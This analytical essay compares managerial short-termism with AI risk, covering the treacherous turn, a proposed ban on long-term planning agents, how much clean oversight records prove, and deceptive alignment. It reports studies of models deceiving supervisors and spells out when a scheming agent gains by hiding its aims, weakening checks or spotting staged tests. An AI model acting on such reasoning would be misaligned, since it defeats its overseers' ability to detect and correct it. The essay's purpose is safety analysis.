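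The argument assumes that managers care only about average earnings. A cautious manager might not accept a 61 percent chance of ruin within ten years, though Foster and Young note that such a manager could spread the risk by running several funds with independent bets. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* proposes a class of contracts that remove the incentive to fake high returns, in a model where managers and investors both learn about the manager's skill over time. The proposal suggests that contracts can do more than Foster and Young's result might imply. It does not refute that result, because discouraging such bets is a different task from identifying skill by returns alone.

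Hedge fund investors can pay large performance fees on gains that later disappear. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied about 6,000 funds from 1995 to 2016. The funds' contracts set performance fees at 19 percent of profits on average, but investors paid 49.6 percent of their overall profits in these fees. Later losses cancelled 60 percent of the gains on which managers had collected fees. Losses in one fund also don't reduce the fees owed to another. For example, with a 20 percent fee, an investor who gains $100 in one fund and loses $60 in another still pays $20, which is half of the $40 overall profit.

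High-water marks should have reduced the problem within each fund, since a manager who loses money must earn it back before charging another performance fee. But after losses, investors often withdrew and managers often closed their funds, which removed that protection. Even funds that lost money over their whole lives collected performance fees of about 0.8 percent of assets a year. These figures don't show how many managers made the kind of bet Foster and Young describe, because honest managers with bad luck would produce much of the same pattern.

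### The case for making managers wait

Deferred pay can still improve a manager's choices, even if it cannot identify skill. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, study a manager whose employer observes the consequences of the manager's action only gradually. Waiting gives the employer more information about what the manager did, but managers usually want their money sooner, so the employer has to promise them more. The best payment date balances the added information against the extra pay.

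Delaying a manager's pay can be expensive. Suppose a manager considers $115 a year from now worth $100 today, a discount rate of 15 percent, while the firm uses a rate of 5 percent. To replace a $100,000 bonus today, the firm must promise $201,000 in five years. At the firm's own rate, that promise costs $158,000 today, 58 percent more than paying the bonus immediately. The delay is worthwhile if the firm can judge the manager's decision much better after five years of results than after one.

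In plan B, an employer who held back the bonus until after month 13 would see the loss, and a manager who knew this would have no reason to choose the plan. Deferral works well against losses that arrive by a known date, such as the end of a research project or a loan, but poorly against the option seller, because each extra year without a loss adds little information.

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in the European Union and Britain required banks to defer part of senior staff's bonuses and to be able to reclaim them. Hoffmann and colleagues' trade-off also applies to these rules. In *Only time will tell*, an earlier draft that discusses pay regulation, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2017) find that the best delay is shorter when the manager has better offers elsewhere. A regulator worried about losing bankers to other countries would therefore have a reason to shorten the delay,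 even though some bad loans would come to light only after the bonuses were paid. Clawbacks avoid the wait but create uncertainty, since an honest banker may have to return a bonus because of bad luck.

Deferring pay can't entirely remove the horizon problem for a manager who is about to leave. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* derives the best contract for a chief executive who can manipulate short-term performance. The contract defers pay, but manipulation still increases in the executive's final years. Preventing all manipulation would weaken the executive's incentive to work hard, so owners do better to accept some.

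### Short-sighted managers and far-sighted agents

Most of these managers look less far ahead than the owners would like. Their planning horizons may be long enough, but their goal horizons are too short. A finance executive who turns down a project returning 16 percent knows it would pay off, but wants to meet this quarter's target or get a good price for shares that have just vested. The option seller doesn't need to plan beyond the current year.

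The evidence therefore supports the second premise and the idea that delayed harm can come from carelessness. It gives much less support to the fear that an agent will behave well for years so that it can later do something its overseers would have stopped. None of the managers in these studies accepted worse results now to gain a position for later, whereas the XZ attacker did two years of unpaid work to gain one.

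The remedies also differ. Owners defer pay to make managers care about later years, whereas the proposal by Cohen and colleagues would stop developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead. Each remedy could be right for its own case. Deferred pay helps when a manager has no strong aims for the distant future, but an agent that already had such aims could simply wait for the reward.

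The deterrent effect of a penalty depends on what the offender has to lose. A banker subject to a clawback wants to keep the money, and an executive who breaks the law may lose a career or go to prison. An AI agent has no salary to defer. Its developer could lower its training score after a bad outcome and train it again, but this would deter the agent only if it cared about that prospect in advance. Threatening to replace the agent would likewise have no effect if it didn't care about being replaced, and would give it a reason to hide its mistakes if it did.

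The law can still hold the developer, or the firm that uses the agent, liable. Both have money and reputations to lose, so they may train and supervise the agent more carefully. But they also have trouble accounting for delayed consequences. A head of engineering who expects to change jobs next year has less reason to ask what the agent's savings will cost the firm in three years.

Career concerns can make executives more or less short-sighted. Fear of losing their jobs pushed the executives in the survey to hit quarterly targets, while the prospect of a long career seems to have restrained younger chief executives in the vesting study. An AI agent may be under neither pressure. Developers often replace a model within a year, but this would make the model short-sighted only if its expected time in use affected its behaviour.

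Unlike hedge fund investors, overseers of AI agents can gather evidence faster by running many copies of the same agent. An investor would need 46 clean years to become 90 percent confident in a single manager. An overseer could get as much evidence in one year by running 46 copies of an agent on separate jobs, if each had the same yearly risk of ruin. This works only if the copies fail independently. If every copy had sold insurance against the same stock market crash, or skipped the backup tests on the same model of storage device, they would all look safe until they failed together.

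## The treacherous turn and the part of it that needs long planning

Most of the executives and fund managers who caused delayed harm gave too little weight to later years. The treacherous turn is a theory about the opposite kind of agent, one willing to wait for something it wants in the future. Such an agent behaves well while it is weak or watched, and stops once defection would succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*.

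### Bostrom's argument step by step

Bostrom tells the treacherous turn as a story, which he summarises as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Driverless trucks crash, military drones fire at civilians, and investigators blame the software's poor judgement. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then develops a more general AI in a sandbox and finds that it too behaves better as it gets smarter. By this time the critics have been wrong for years, and large industries depend on the technology. The researchers release the AI, and it turns on them.

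The trend can reverse because an AI can behave well for two reasons. It may share its developers' aims, or it may have other aims and understand that the developers would retrain it or shut it down if it behaved badly. The better the second kind of AI understands this, the fewer mistakes it makes, so test results improve in both cases.

Few steps in the argument require the AI to look far ahead.

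| Step | Needs a long goal horizon? | Needs a long planning horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from experience that smarter AI is safer | No | No |
| The agent has an aim its overseers would oppose | No | No |
| It realises that they would stop it if it acted on the aim now | No | No |
| It prefers a large gain later to a small chance of one now | Yes | No |
| It passes each test as it comes | No | No |
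| It prepares an opening, for instance by gaining access or weakening checks | Yes | Yes |
| It recognises that defection would now succeed | No | No |

Waiting requires a long goal horizon because the agent has to care about what happens after many more checks. How long it would wait depends on its discount factor and on the risk of exposure. Suppose defection would succeed with probability p₀ today and p₁ in T days. The agent discounts the future by γ per day, and on each day of waiting there is a chance s that its overseers find it out and stop it. Leaving aside what it earns in the meantime and what it loses by failing, the agent does better to wait if

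γᵀ(1 − s)ᵀp₁ > p₀

Let p₀ be 1 percent and p₁ 50 percent. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worthwhile for up to 37 days. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 389 days if there is no risk of exposure, but only 129 days if the daily risk is 2 percent. A risk of exposure therefore works like extra discounting, so close oversight gives a badly motivated agent a reason to defect early, while it is still likely to fail.

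The agent only needs to expect to be stronger later and, like the pension saver, to follow a simple rule such as "do the job until defection would work". It doesn't have to forecast any of those 389 days in detail. It does need to plan far ahead when it has to create its own opportunity to defect.

### Planned and opportunistic turns

In a planned turn, the agent behaves well in order to defect later, while in an opportunistic turn it defects when a chance appears, and its earlier good conduct need not have been a pretence. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI risk, covers only the planned kind, since it defines the turn as the act of an AI that "has been pretending to be aligned". Bostrom's version is broader and includes an AI that has nothing to hide until it finds a better way to reach its goal. In his example, the AI's final goal is to make its sponsor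 happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money, and its work improves as it becomes more capable. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

The *Treacherous Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, gives another reason the earlier cooperation might be sincere. A weak agent may get more of what it wants by trading with others than by fighting them. Once it can take what it wants by force, trade is no longer its best option, even though its aims haven't changed.

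Suppose the retailer's agent wants to control as much computing capacity as it can. An agent making a planned turn would test the backups faithfully, use its good record to ask for authority to approve its own purchases, and start buying capacity for itself once it had that authority. An agent making an opportunistic turn would do the same good work without this plan. If a busy engineer gave it the authority for convenience in September, it would start buying that afternoon. The monthly reports through August would be identical in both cases. The opportunistic agent might not have a long goal horizon, because extra capacity could help it reach a target for the end of September.

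Planned turns also vary in how much planning they need. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, mentions an agent that behaves harmlessly until a fixed date, by which its developers should have deployed it. This takes almost no planning, but the agent may still be in a laboratory on that date. At the other extreme, Bostrom imagines an AI that expects its developers to replace it with another that has similar aims. It deliberately malfunctions in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it afterwards, so that they trust its successor more. It would have to predict what they will learn from the failure and how they will design the next system. The XZ attacker's scheme was between these extremes and involved two years of useful work and a gradual takeover of the project's releases.

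An agent can also move from one kind of turn to the other. If Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI thought of the electrodes while it was still weak, it might hide the idea and from then on behave well as part of a plan to use them once nobody could stop it.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

On April 5, 2024, Cohen and colleagues published a proposal in *Science* to ban some long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition depends mainly on the goal horizon, since an agent with a crude plan for a distant goal would qualify. They don't specify how long the horizon must be.

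The danger is clearest for reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent trying to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process, if it can, when they may at some point withhold that reward. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained that he assumes the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, gathers information when the benefits outweigh the downsides, can experiment with its own inputs without giving up much, and doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would be worthwhile. If a takeover is possible, such an agent would probably attempt one, set its reward to the maximum and then keep reducing the chance that anyone could interrupt it.

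That last step depends on the goal horizon. In the same interview, Cohen describes an alternative design in which an agent works with one person in a sealed room and cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. The agent might fully understand how its advice would affect the outside world, but it would have no reason to influence that world. A long planning horizon would do no harm in this design because the goal horizon is short. It is a separate question whether ordinary training produces agents that pursue reward, or any other goal, beyond the current episode.

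A test could reveal the danger only by offering the agent what looks like a chance to escape control. Offering a real chance is unsafe because the agent might take it. A fake chance avoids that risk, but a dangerous agent that recognises the fake will decline, as a well-intentioned agent would, so the test can't distinguish them. Researchers can still learn from agents that don't recognise the fake. Cohen objects that this might work for years and produce hundreds of papers, yet have no bearing on the first agent that does recognise it.

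Fake openings could still deter an agent that recognises most of them. Suppose overseers stage 99 fake openings for every real one, and the agent always recognises a real opening but mistakes 10 percent of the fakes for real. An opening that looks real to this agent has only a 9 percent chance of being real, so a cautious agent would not act on it. If the agent mistakes one fake in 1,000, the chance rises to 91 percent. Cohen's argument is therefore strongest for agents that are nearly perfect at recognising tests. Fake openings could restrain a less accurate agent even if they never reveal its aims.

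### The proposed ban and its critics

The ban would apply only above a certain level of capability. Cohen and colleagues would also require reporting, controls on production, and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. In the interview, Cohen suggests that regulators list dangerous capabilities and estimate how much computing it would take to train an agent that has them. Systems trained with less computing would be exempt, as would pure imitators of human behaviour, which he doesn't expect to do anything radically superhuman. Other countries could join by treaty. He would relax the rules if researchers learned how to make long-term planners safe.

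Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless agents. He thinks some long-term planners would be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to tell them from the dangerous ones. In the choice between plans A and B, the far-sighted agent that shared the overseer's aims avoided a loss that the short-sighted one accepted. A ban that covered far-sighted agents at this level of ability would remove that agent and leave the short-sighted one in use.

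The limit on computing is also hard to set. Cohen's guess in the interview ranged from "10 to the 20 something" operations to perhaps 10 to the 30-something. For comparison, Osogami estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Osogami also objects to measuring training, because agents gain much of their reasoning ability from computation while in use. A model below the training limit could search through many more plans if its user paid for the computing.

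Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators allow sequences of T actions. This would limit what an agent could do between checks, but if a treacherous agent intends to defect at action T, every shorter sequence will look safe. Also, the rule limits run length but not the goal horizon, so an agent that keeps notes between runs could continue where it left off.

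The word "designed" in Cohen and colleagues' definition may also make the ban's scope unclear. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners that owed most of their ability to imitating human text. If developers built an agent to finish programming tasks and unintentionally gave it longer-range aims, it isn't obvious that the ban would apply.

According to Cohen, academics who disagree with him mostly reply that they don't speculate, or that other risks worry them more. He is right that neither is a reason to think the argument is wrong. But the argument also depends on assumptions about trained agents' goals, and a critic can reasonably ask for evidence for those assumptions before supporting a ban.

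### What a clean record proves

If a treacherous agent never makes a mistake, no number of successful checks can count against it. Let p be the overseer's initial probability that an agent is waiting to defect, and s the chance that a waiting agent gives itself away in any one check. Assume for now that an honest agent always passes. After n clean checks, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is waiting as

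p(1 − s)ⁿ / (p(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − p)

With p at 5 percent, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a slip per check | After 100 clean checks | After 1,000 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 4.95 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 4.5 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.7 percent | Practically zero |

The checks are informative only because a waiting agent might slip. More checks help if there is some chance of a slip in each one, but even 1,000 checks provide no evidence of honesty if a waiting agent passes them as easily as an honest one. A waiting agent would probably have passed the retailer's eight monthly reviews of downtime and spending just as easily as an honest one.

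False alarms weaken the evidence further, because honest agents also do things that look suspicious, such as misreporting a result by mistake. If an honest agent appeared to slip in 1 percent of checks and a waiting agent in 2 percent, 100 clean checks would lower the probability that the agent is waiting from 5 percent to only 1.9 percent, because a clean record would be unlikely for either.

A hedge fund manager who sells options can't prevent bad luck, so a long record eventually becomes informative. An agent that is waiting to defect chooses when to do it, so its overseers can't rely on chance to expose it in the same way and have to depend on its mistakes.

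### Would a waiting agent slip?

Some critics expect an AI's first attempts at deception to be early and clumsy. An AI has to grasp that people are watching before it can think of deceiving them, and it will presumably be bad at deception when it starts. Goertzel's essay *Superintelligence* (2015), named after Bostrom's book, reviewed Bostrom's arguments. The view that a badly motivated AI would reveal itself before it had learned to deceive is associated with Goertzel, and later discussions call it the "sordid stumble". The disagreement is largely about how long the clumsy period would last and how obvious the AI's bad aims would be during it.

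Recent incidents partly support the critics. The agent that invented several identities in a British government test in July 2026 failed to fool the maintainer it was pressuring. Such failures are some evidence that today's systems do not scheme flawlessly. But overseers see only the attempts that fail, and an AI that turns opportunistically need not make clumsy attempts first. Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI, for example, might not consider the electrodes until it was already able to use them.

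Suppose the initial 5 percent consists of a 4 percent chance of a waiting agent that slips in 2 percent of checks and a 1 percent chance of one that never slips. After 100 clean checks, the total probability of a waiting agent is 1.6 percent, and about two-thirds of that is the probability of one that never slips. However long the checks continue, the total stays above 1 percent. If developers respond to each visible slip by retraining the agent until the slips stop, they may have made it honest or only more careful, and they can't tell which from the clean checks that follow.

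A waiting agent mostly does honest work, as the XZ attacker did before 2024. This weakens another objection, that the agent has to keep up its deception at every step. If every step required a lie, and each check carried a 2 percent chance of a slip, the agent would get through 100 checks only 13 percent of the time. In practice, the agent risks exposure when somebody asks about its aims, when it writes its plans down or when it meets a fake opening. An overseer who wants to expose it should therefore create more of those occasions, rather than simply count more ordinary tasks as checks. The agent's limited ability to reason without writing makes it more likely to write its plans down, which can expose it if somebody reads them.

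Running many copies of an agent increases the chance that one of them slips. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1 percent chance of a slip in each round of checks, the chance of at least one slip per round is 63 percent. This calculation again assumes that the copies behave independently, which is more likely if they do different work.

More copies also mean more opportunities to defect. Osogami similarly argues that when agents search partly at random for solutions, having more of them makes it more likely that one will find a loophole. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of a slip and a 0.01 percent chance of a real opening in each round. A slip comes first about ten times in eleven whether there is one copy or 100, but both happen sooner with 100.

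Running many copies is a safeguard only if overseers act quickly on the first slip. If they need 30 rounds to notice it and stop every copy, the chance that an opening appears in the meantime is 0.3 percent with one copy and 26 percent with 100.

### Deception under a supervisor

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models deceive a supervisor during a long project. One model, the performer, does 14 consulting tasks for a fictional start-up, from estimating market size to writing the launch plan. Later tasks build on earlier answers. A second model supervises, gives feedback and allows up to three attempts at each task. It also keeps running scores from −1 to 1 for its trust in the performer, satisfaction with the work and comfort with the relationship.

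Random events put the performer under pressure. They involve conflicting goals, competition, moral dilemmas, orders from above or missing information, each at one of four levels. At the lowest level, part of a customer survey might be missing, and at the highest, all the main research results might be lost. After the project, a third model reads the entire record and marks each exchange as deceptive or not. Xu and colleagues ran each of 11 models 20 times, using the same sequences of events for every model.

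| Model | Released | Share of exchanges marked deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 25 percent |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 31 percent |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 34 percent |
| o3 | April 2025 | 41 percent |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 64 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 76 percent |
| DeepSeek V3 | March 2025 | 79 percent |

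Most of the deception was making things up, with less concealment or evasion. In a closer study of two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1, the rate of deception rose as pressure went from low to high. But at the highest level GPT-4o became more honest, apparently because the most alarming events led it to remind itself to be reliable.

Some deceptions grew over time. Xu and colleagues describe a "chain of deception", in which a performer drifts from its instructions and ends up inventing facts unless the supervisor corrects it. In one case the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the round number when citing documents. The model kept failing to do so, then claimed to have "internalized" the requirement.

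These results show lasting dishonesty under pressure, but they are poor evidence of planned delay. The performer gains nothing by being honest early and deceptive later, because trust affects the supervisor's feedback but doesn't earn the performer more access or a bigger prize. The models that deceived most ended up with the least trust, and DeepSeek V3's average score was below −0.75. An agent preparing a treacherous turn would try to build up trust before using it.

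One comparison in the study does concern delay. Xu and colleagues had the auditor judge the same projects twice, once seeing only the step right after each event and once seeing everything up to that point. With the longer view, it found 7.1 percent more deception. Up to 12.6 percent of those extra cases were subtle omissions or false statements that came several turns after the event. That is less than 1 percent of all the deception the auditor found, though Xu and colleagues call it a substantial portion. An auditor with more text to read may also raise more false alarms. And a false statement several turns later could be an unplanned attempt to cover up an earlier one.

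These rates also cannot be used as the chance of a slip in the clean-record calculation, because they measure how often a model lies when it is struggling with a task, and a patient agent would have good reason to avoid those lies. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was less than half that of V3, which was released five months earlier. The newer model may be more honest, or it may deceive in ways the auditor misses.

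Studies from 2026 measure deception more carefully but don't settle whether agents plan it in advance. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied agents that bid against each other and found deception rates above 84 percent even when nobody had told them deception was allowed. Explicit permission made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help it win. A lie in a bidding contest is meant to work at once or within a few turns. *DecepEval* (2026) includes long workflows in which agents must report honestly on their progress and correct errors as they go, which is closer to the retailer's monthly reports.

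*AgentDecept* (2026) points out that a long interaction isn't enough by itself, because an agent may hide a failure with a later action or correct a false claim before the task ends. It gives agents the same task with and without pressure and judges each claim when the agent makes it. To test for planned delay, researchers could similarly compare agents under constant pressure, telling only some of them that a clean record would later earn them wider access and lighter checks. If those agents were more honest than the rest before the promotion and less honest after it, that would be evidence that they had been waiting for it.

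## Whether training gives agents goals that reach past the check

An agent that deliberately waits to defect has to care about something that will happen many checks from now. Whether agents come to care about such things depends on how developers train them. Much of the third premise, that an agent could have reason to choose a course that does harm later, therefore depends on training too. An agent can still do harm through carelessness without caring about the future. A training score that stops at the end of an episode does not directly reward concern for what happens afterward.

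### Different goals with the same score

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains a model to collect gold coins and counts them after ten minutes. The model might come to want as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or as many as possible forever. If collecting quickly is best for both goals, they lead to the same actions and the same score. Nothing that happens after the count can affect the score, so training never directly rewards the longer-term goal. But training doesn't discourage that goal either, so it could arise for some other reason and survive.

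The two goals lead to different actions when the model can give up coins now for more coins later. A model that spent its last two minutes building a mine would have fewer coins at the count, so training would make that choice less likely.

Suppose the developer had trained the retailer's ordering agent in one-month episodes. An agent that honestly cared about the state of the database in November would run the backup tests in March, use some computing time and score slightly worse than one that skipped them. An agent with a hostile long-term goal that understood the scoring would do whatever scored best. Short episodes can therefore train an agent out of honest long-term planning without removing a hostile long-term goal.

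An agent's goals can also end up reaching less far ahead than its training score would suggest. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes an environment in which the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. The score depends only on the light, but an agent whose goal is to press the button behaves identically to one whose goal is to light the lamp.

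Suppose an agent has learned to press a button that turns on a light. Cutting the wire between them would help show why it presses. If the agent wanted light, it would look for another switch. If it wanted to press buttons, or had merely learned to press without having any goal, it would carry on. This is a rough way to distinguish goals from habits, because an agent with a goal changes its behaviour when the old method stops working, while a habit continues. Most experiments on AI agents' persistence don't disable the method the agent learned, so their results could often be explained by either a goal or a habit.

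### When pretending pays

A model's objective might differ from the one its developers train it for. If it performs well in training only to stop them from changing its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They give three conditions for it:

1. The model's objective extends across parameter updates, which are the adjustments that training makes to the model.
2. The model understands that training selects it for achieving a particular objective, and it has some idea what that objective is.
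3. The model expects the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training ends or because of something the model does.

A model whose objective covers only the present has no reason to protect that objective from the next update. A model that doesn't know that training selects for certain behaviour sees no connection between how it behaves now and what it can do later. And if the threat of modification never ends, behaving well never gives the model a chance to pursue its objective.

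Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and the developers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in either of those runs, they change its objective to A, so it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A both times, it can go to B in all three remaining runs.

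Whether waiting is better for the robot depends on how patient it is. If it discounts each later run by a factor of γ, waiting is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, compared with 1 for going to B immediately, so waiting is better only if γ is above about 0.68. With 1,000 training runs followed by unlimited use, γ would have to exceed about 0.995, which is an effective horizon of about 190 runs. A robot that worked out its situation only near the end of training would need much less patience.

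The robot would gain far less if it couldn't tell training from use. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it might then gamble by going to B at random in some runs. Under the rules of their example, the best gamble reaches B only about 1.13 times on average and exposes the robot during training about four times in five. But they doubt that developers could hide the difference between training and use from an advanced model. It might notice that it had run for longer than before, accumulated more memories, or faced a problem that nobody could have simulated.

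The most uncertain condition is that the agent has an objective that extends across training updates. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would favour such an objective. They consider it most plausible when good performance requires one, for instance when actions have permanent consequences in later episodes. A developer might set up training this way to stop agents from neglecting backups.

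### Goals beyond the episode

Carlsmith calls goals of this sort "beyond-episode goals" and gives several reasons to expect them. Goals don't obviously come with time limits. A model given five minutes to solve each math problem might still care about the solution after the time is up. Making it stop caring at that point could take extra work that developers may not know how to do.

Models may also plan in actions rather than calendar time. In training, a model might learn to finish its work within 100 clicks, which could take a few seconds in a simulation. In an office where people take days to answer messages, the same 100 clicks could take weeks. A goal that fit within a training episode when measured in clicks could therefore extend far beyond the episode's length in calendar time.

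Third, a model might start with a jumble of impulses and rules of thumb and later organise them into one long-term goal, as some people do after studying moral philosophy. Carlsmith doubts that this example predicts much about AI. Many capable people never reflect on their aims in this way, and those who do often still choose near-term ones.

Training might even give a model a distant goal because that goal would lead it to pretend, which would raise its score. Suppose a model's curiosity about the current task distracts it and lowers its score. If it instead wanted to satisfy its curiosity over the next century, it might concentrate on scoring well now so that the goal survives training. But training changes a model in tiny steps and generally keeps changes that improve the score. Extending the model's curiosity by an hour gives it no reason to pretend, so this first step towards the distant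 goal wouldn't raise its score. Carlsmith compares this with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the connections in his brain would make him devote his life to the distant future. Carlsmith still doesn't rule this route out, because people have poor intuitions about what a search through billions of parameters can find.

However, training does not directly support a goal that extends beyond the episode, and penalises it whenever it reduces reward. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging humanity to solve the problem within a century would score badly. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately. For example, they could offer the gold-coin model a choice between coins now and more coins after the count, and train it not to wait. This works best before the model understands the training process, because afterwards a model with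 a long-term goal might take the coins now to look short-sighted.

Carlsmith also suspects that deception may require an AI to pursue a goal more consistently than most jobs do. A capable assistant could rely largely on good habits, but a schemer has to calculate whether behaving well still serves its goal, and be able to override those habits when it doesn't.

Carlsmith and Hubinger also differ on whether a distant goal would last once a model had begun to hide it. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the goal may then "crystallize", because it no longer affects the model's behaviour in training and so training puts little pressure on it to change. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who stacks bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking, and he might well come to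 love bricks. If a model's skills and goals are as entangled as a person's, training could wear away a distant goal even while the model successfully hid it.

These arguments show that training could produce such goals, but not how often it does. The best argument that it won't is that such goals reduce reward, but this applies only when the agent's long-term and short-term goals conflict during training. A developer who wants to know how much protection this gives should therefore count those conflicts. If the agent never had a chance to sacrifice this month's score for a better one next year, its good score is no evidence of what it would do if it had that chance.

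### Longer tasks and longer episodes

As agents take on longer tasks, developers have reason to train them on longer episodes, which directly teaches them to care about a longer period. Carlsmith considers a model that wants only the reward for its current episode. If seizing control of the scoring process would take six months to increase its reward, the model has no reason to try in a one-month episode, but it might in a one-year episode. Such a model can start to behave like a schemer even though its goal never extends past the episode.

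The basic case against beyond-episode goals is the same whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year, because no practical episode rewards a model for caring about the next century. Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. His reason is that they train a model to think about later consequences and predict them well, and a model could use both abilities to pursue a longer-term goal. He admits that part of this is a hazy intuition.

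Year-long episodes are impractical because the developer has to wait a year for each result. The developer can instead reward actions now based on their predicted long-term effects. If this works, the model acquires a long-term goal, as the developer intended. But predictions are less precise than results. An evaluator may correctly judge that a decision will make a company successful in three years but miss the damage it does to others, so several different long-term goals could earn the same reward. Safety training also covers distant outcomes, since developers want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade.

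Developers can accidentally lengthen an episode by correcting its reward later. If a model's goal is a high stored reward, the correction gives it a reason to influence what happens between the episode and the change. At worst, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from ever editing the stored reward.

### Short-sighted learners that collected later rewards

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues show how behaviour can serve the future without any goal that concerns it. Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous choices, with these rewards:

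| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so cooperating is better only for an agent with a discount factor above 0.5. These agents had a discount factor of zero, and with ordinary training they almost always defected. Cooperation appeared when an outer loop replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, and it was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

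Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and tested them separately. To test whether the outer loop had its effect because it covered a longer period, they replaced the copying with a second learner that added up rewards over one or more rounds. Cooperation then appeared only if this learner added up rewards over more than one round.

The other cause doesn't require an outer loop. In a method called Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With the discount factor still at zero, three of five runs settled into cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that cooperates steadily gets 0 each round. If it starts to defect, it gets 0.5 once and then −0.5 in every round after that, so its estimate for defecting soon falls and it goes back to cooperating. The agent is responding to a correlation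 between its past and present choices, without calculating what will happen in the next round.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. This method, which they call context swapping, brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent with ten agents and copying after every round. Context swapping did not work well in their simulated news service, where recommendation systems could raise their accuracy by changing what users liked. The outer loop increased the change in users only among systems that were more than 60 percent accurate, so a developer who tested only weak systems would have missed the increase.

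These results concern habits. In the prisoner's dilemma with the outer loop, each agent's whole policy was a single number, its probability of defecting, which could not represent a future round or a desire for one. Carlsmith notes that researchers also create an outer loop when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best, although he expects this to have much less influence than training itself.

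### How language models trade the present against the future

Researchers can also test how patient language models are by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) did this with a standard set of 27 questions in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. In the usual formula, an amount r due in t days is worth r/(1 + kt) now, so a higher k means less patience. People had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 due in a year worth roughly $17 today. The models' k was three to eight times lower, which makes the same $100 worth between $39 and $63.

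The patience that suggests a long goal horizon was unstable. Reasoning in writing before answering made one small model less patient and a model twice its size more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money was needed within one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

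Qwen3-4B's seemingly patient choices, then, often came from a habit of picking an option by its position. The leading models' answers are better evidence of something like a goal, since they changed with the deadline, as they would if the models had one. But the money was hypothetical, and an agent can give patient financial advice without having any goal of its own for next year.

The wording of a question also affects a model's patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt told them to be future-oriented. The models that handled these instructions correctly also leaned towards the future when they answered as AI decision-makers, which is more relevant to the third premise. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues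 that language models have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases from their training data. If so, some of this patience may belong to the model itself, though the effect of prompts suggests that whoever writes the instructions can still change much of it.

An agent's choices alone may not reveal why it neglects the future. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a statistical model that estimates several causes together. An agent may give distant consequences little weight, fail to consider them, or repeat its last action. The retailer's agent could have skipped 35 weekly backup tests for any of these reasons. Only the first would be a preference about time, and making the agent more patient would not help if it was repeating last week's choice.

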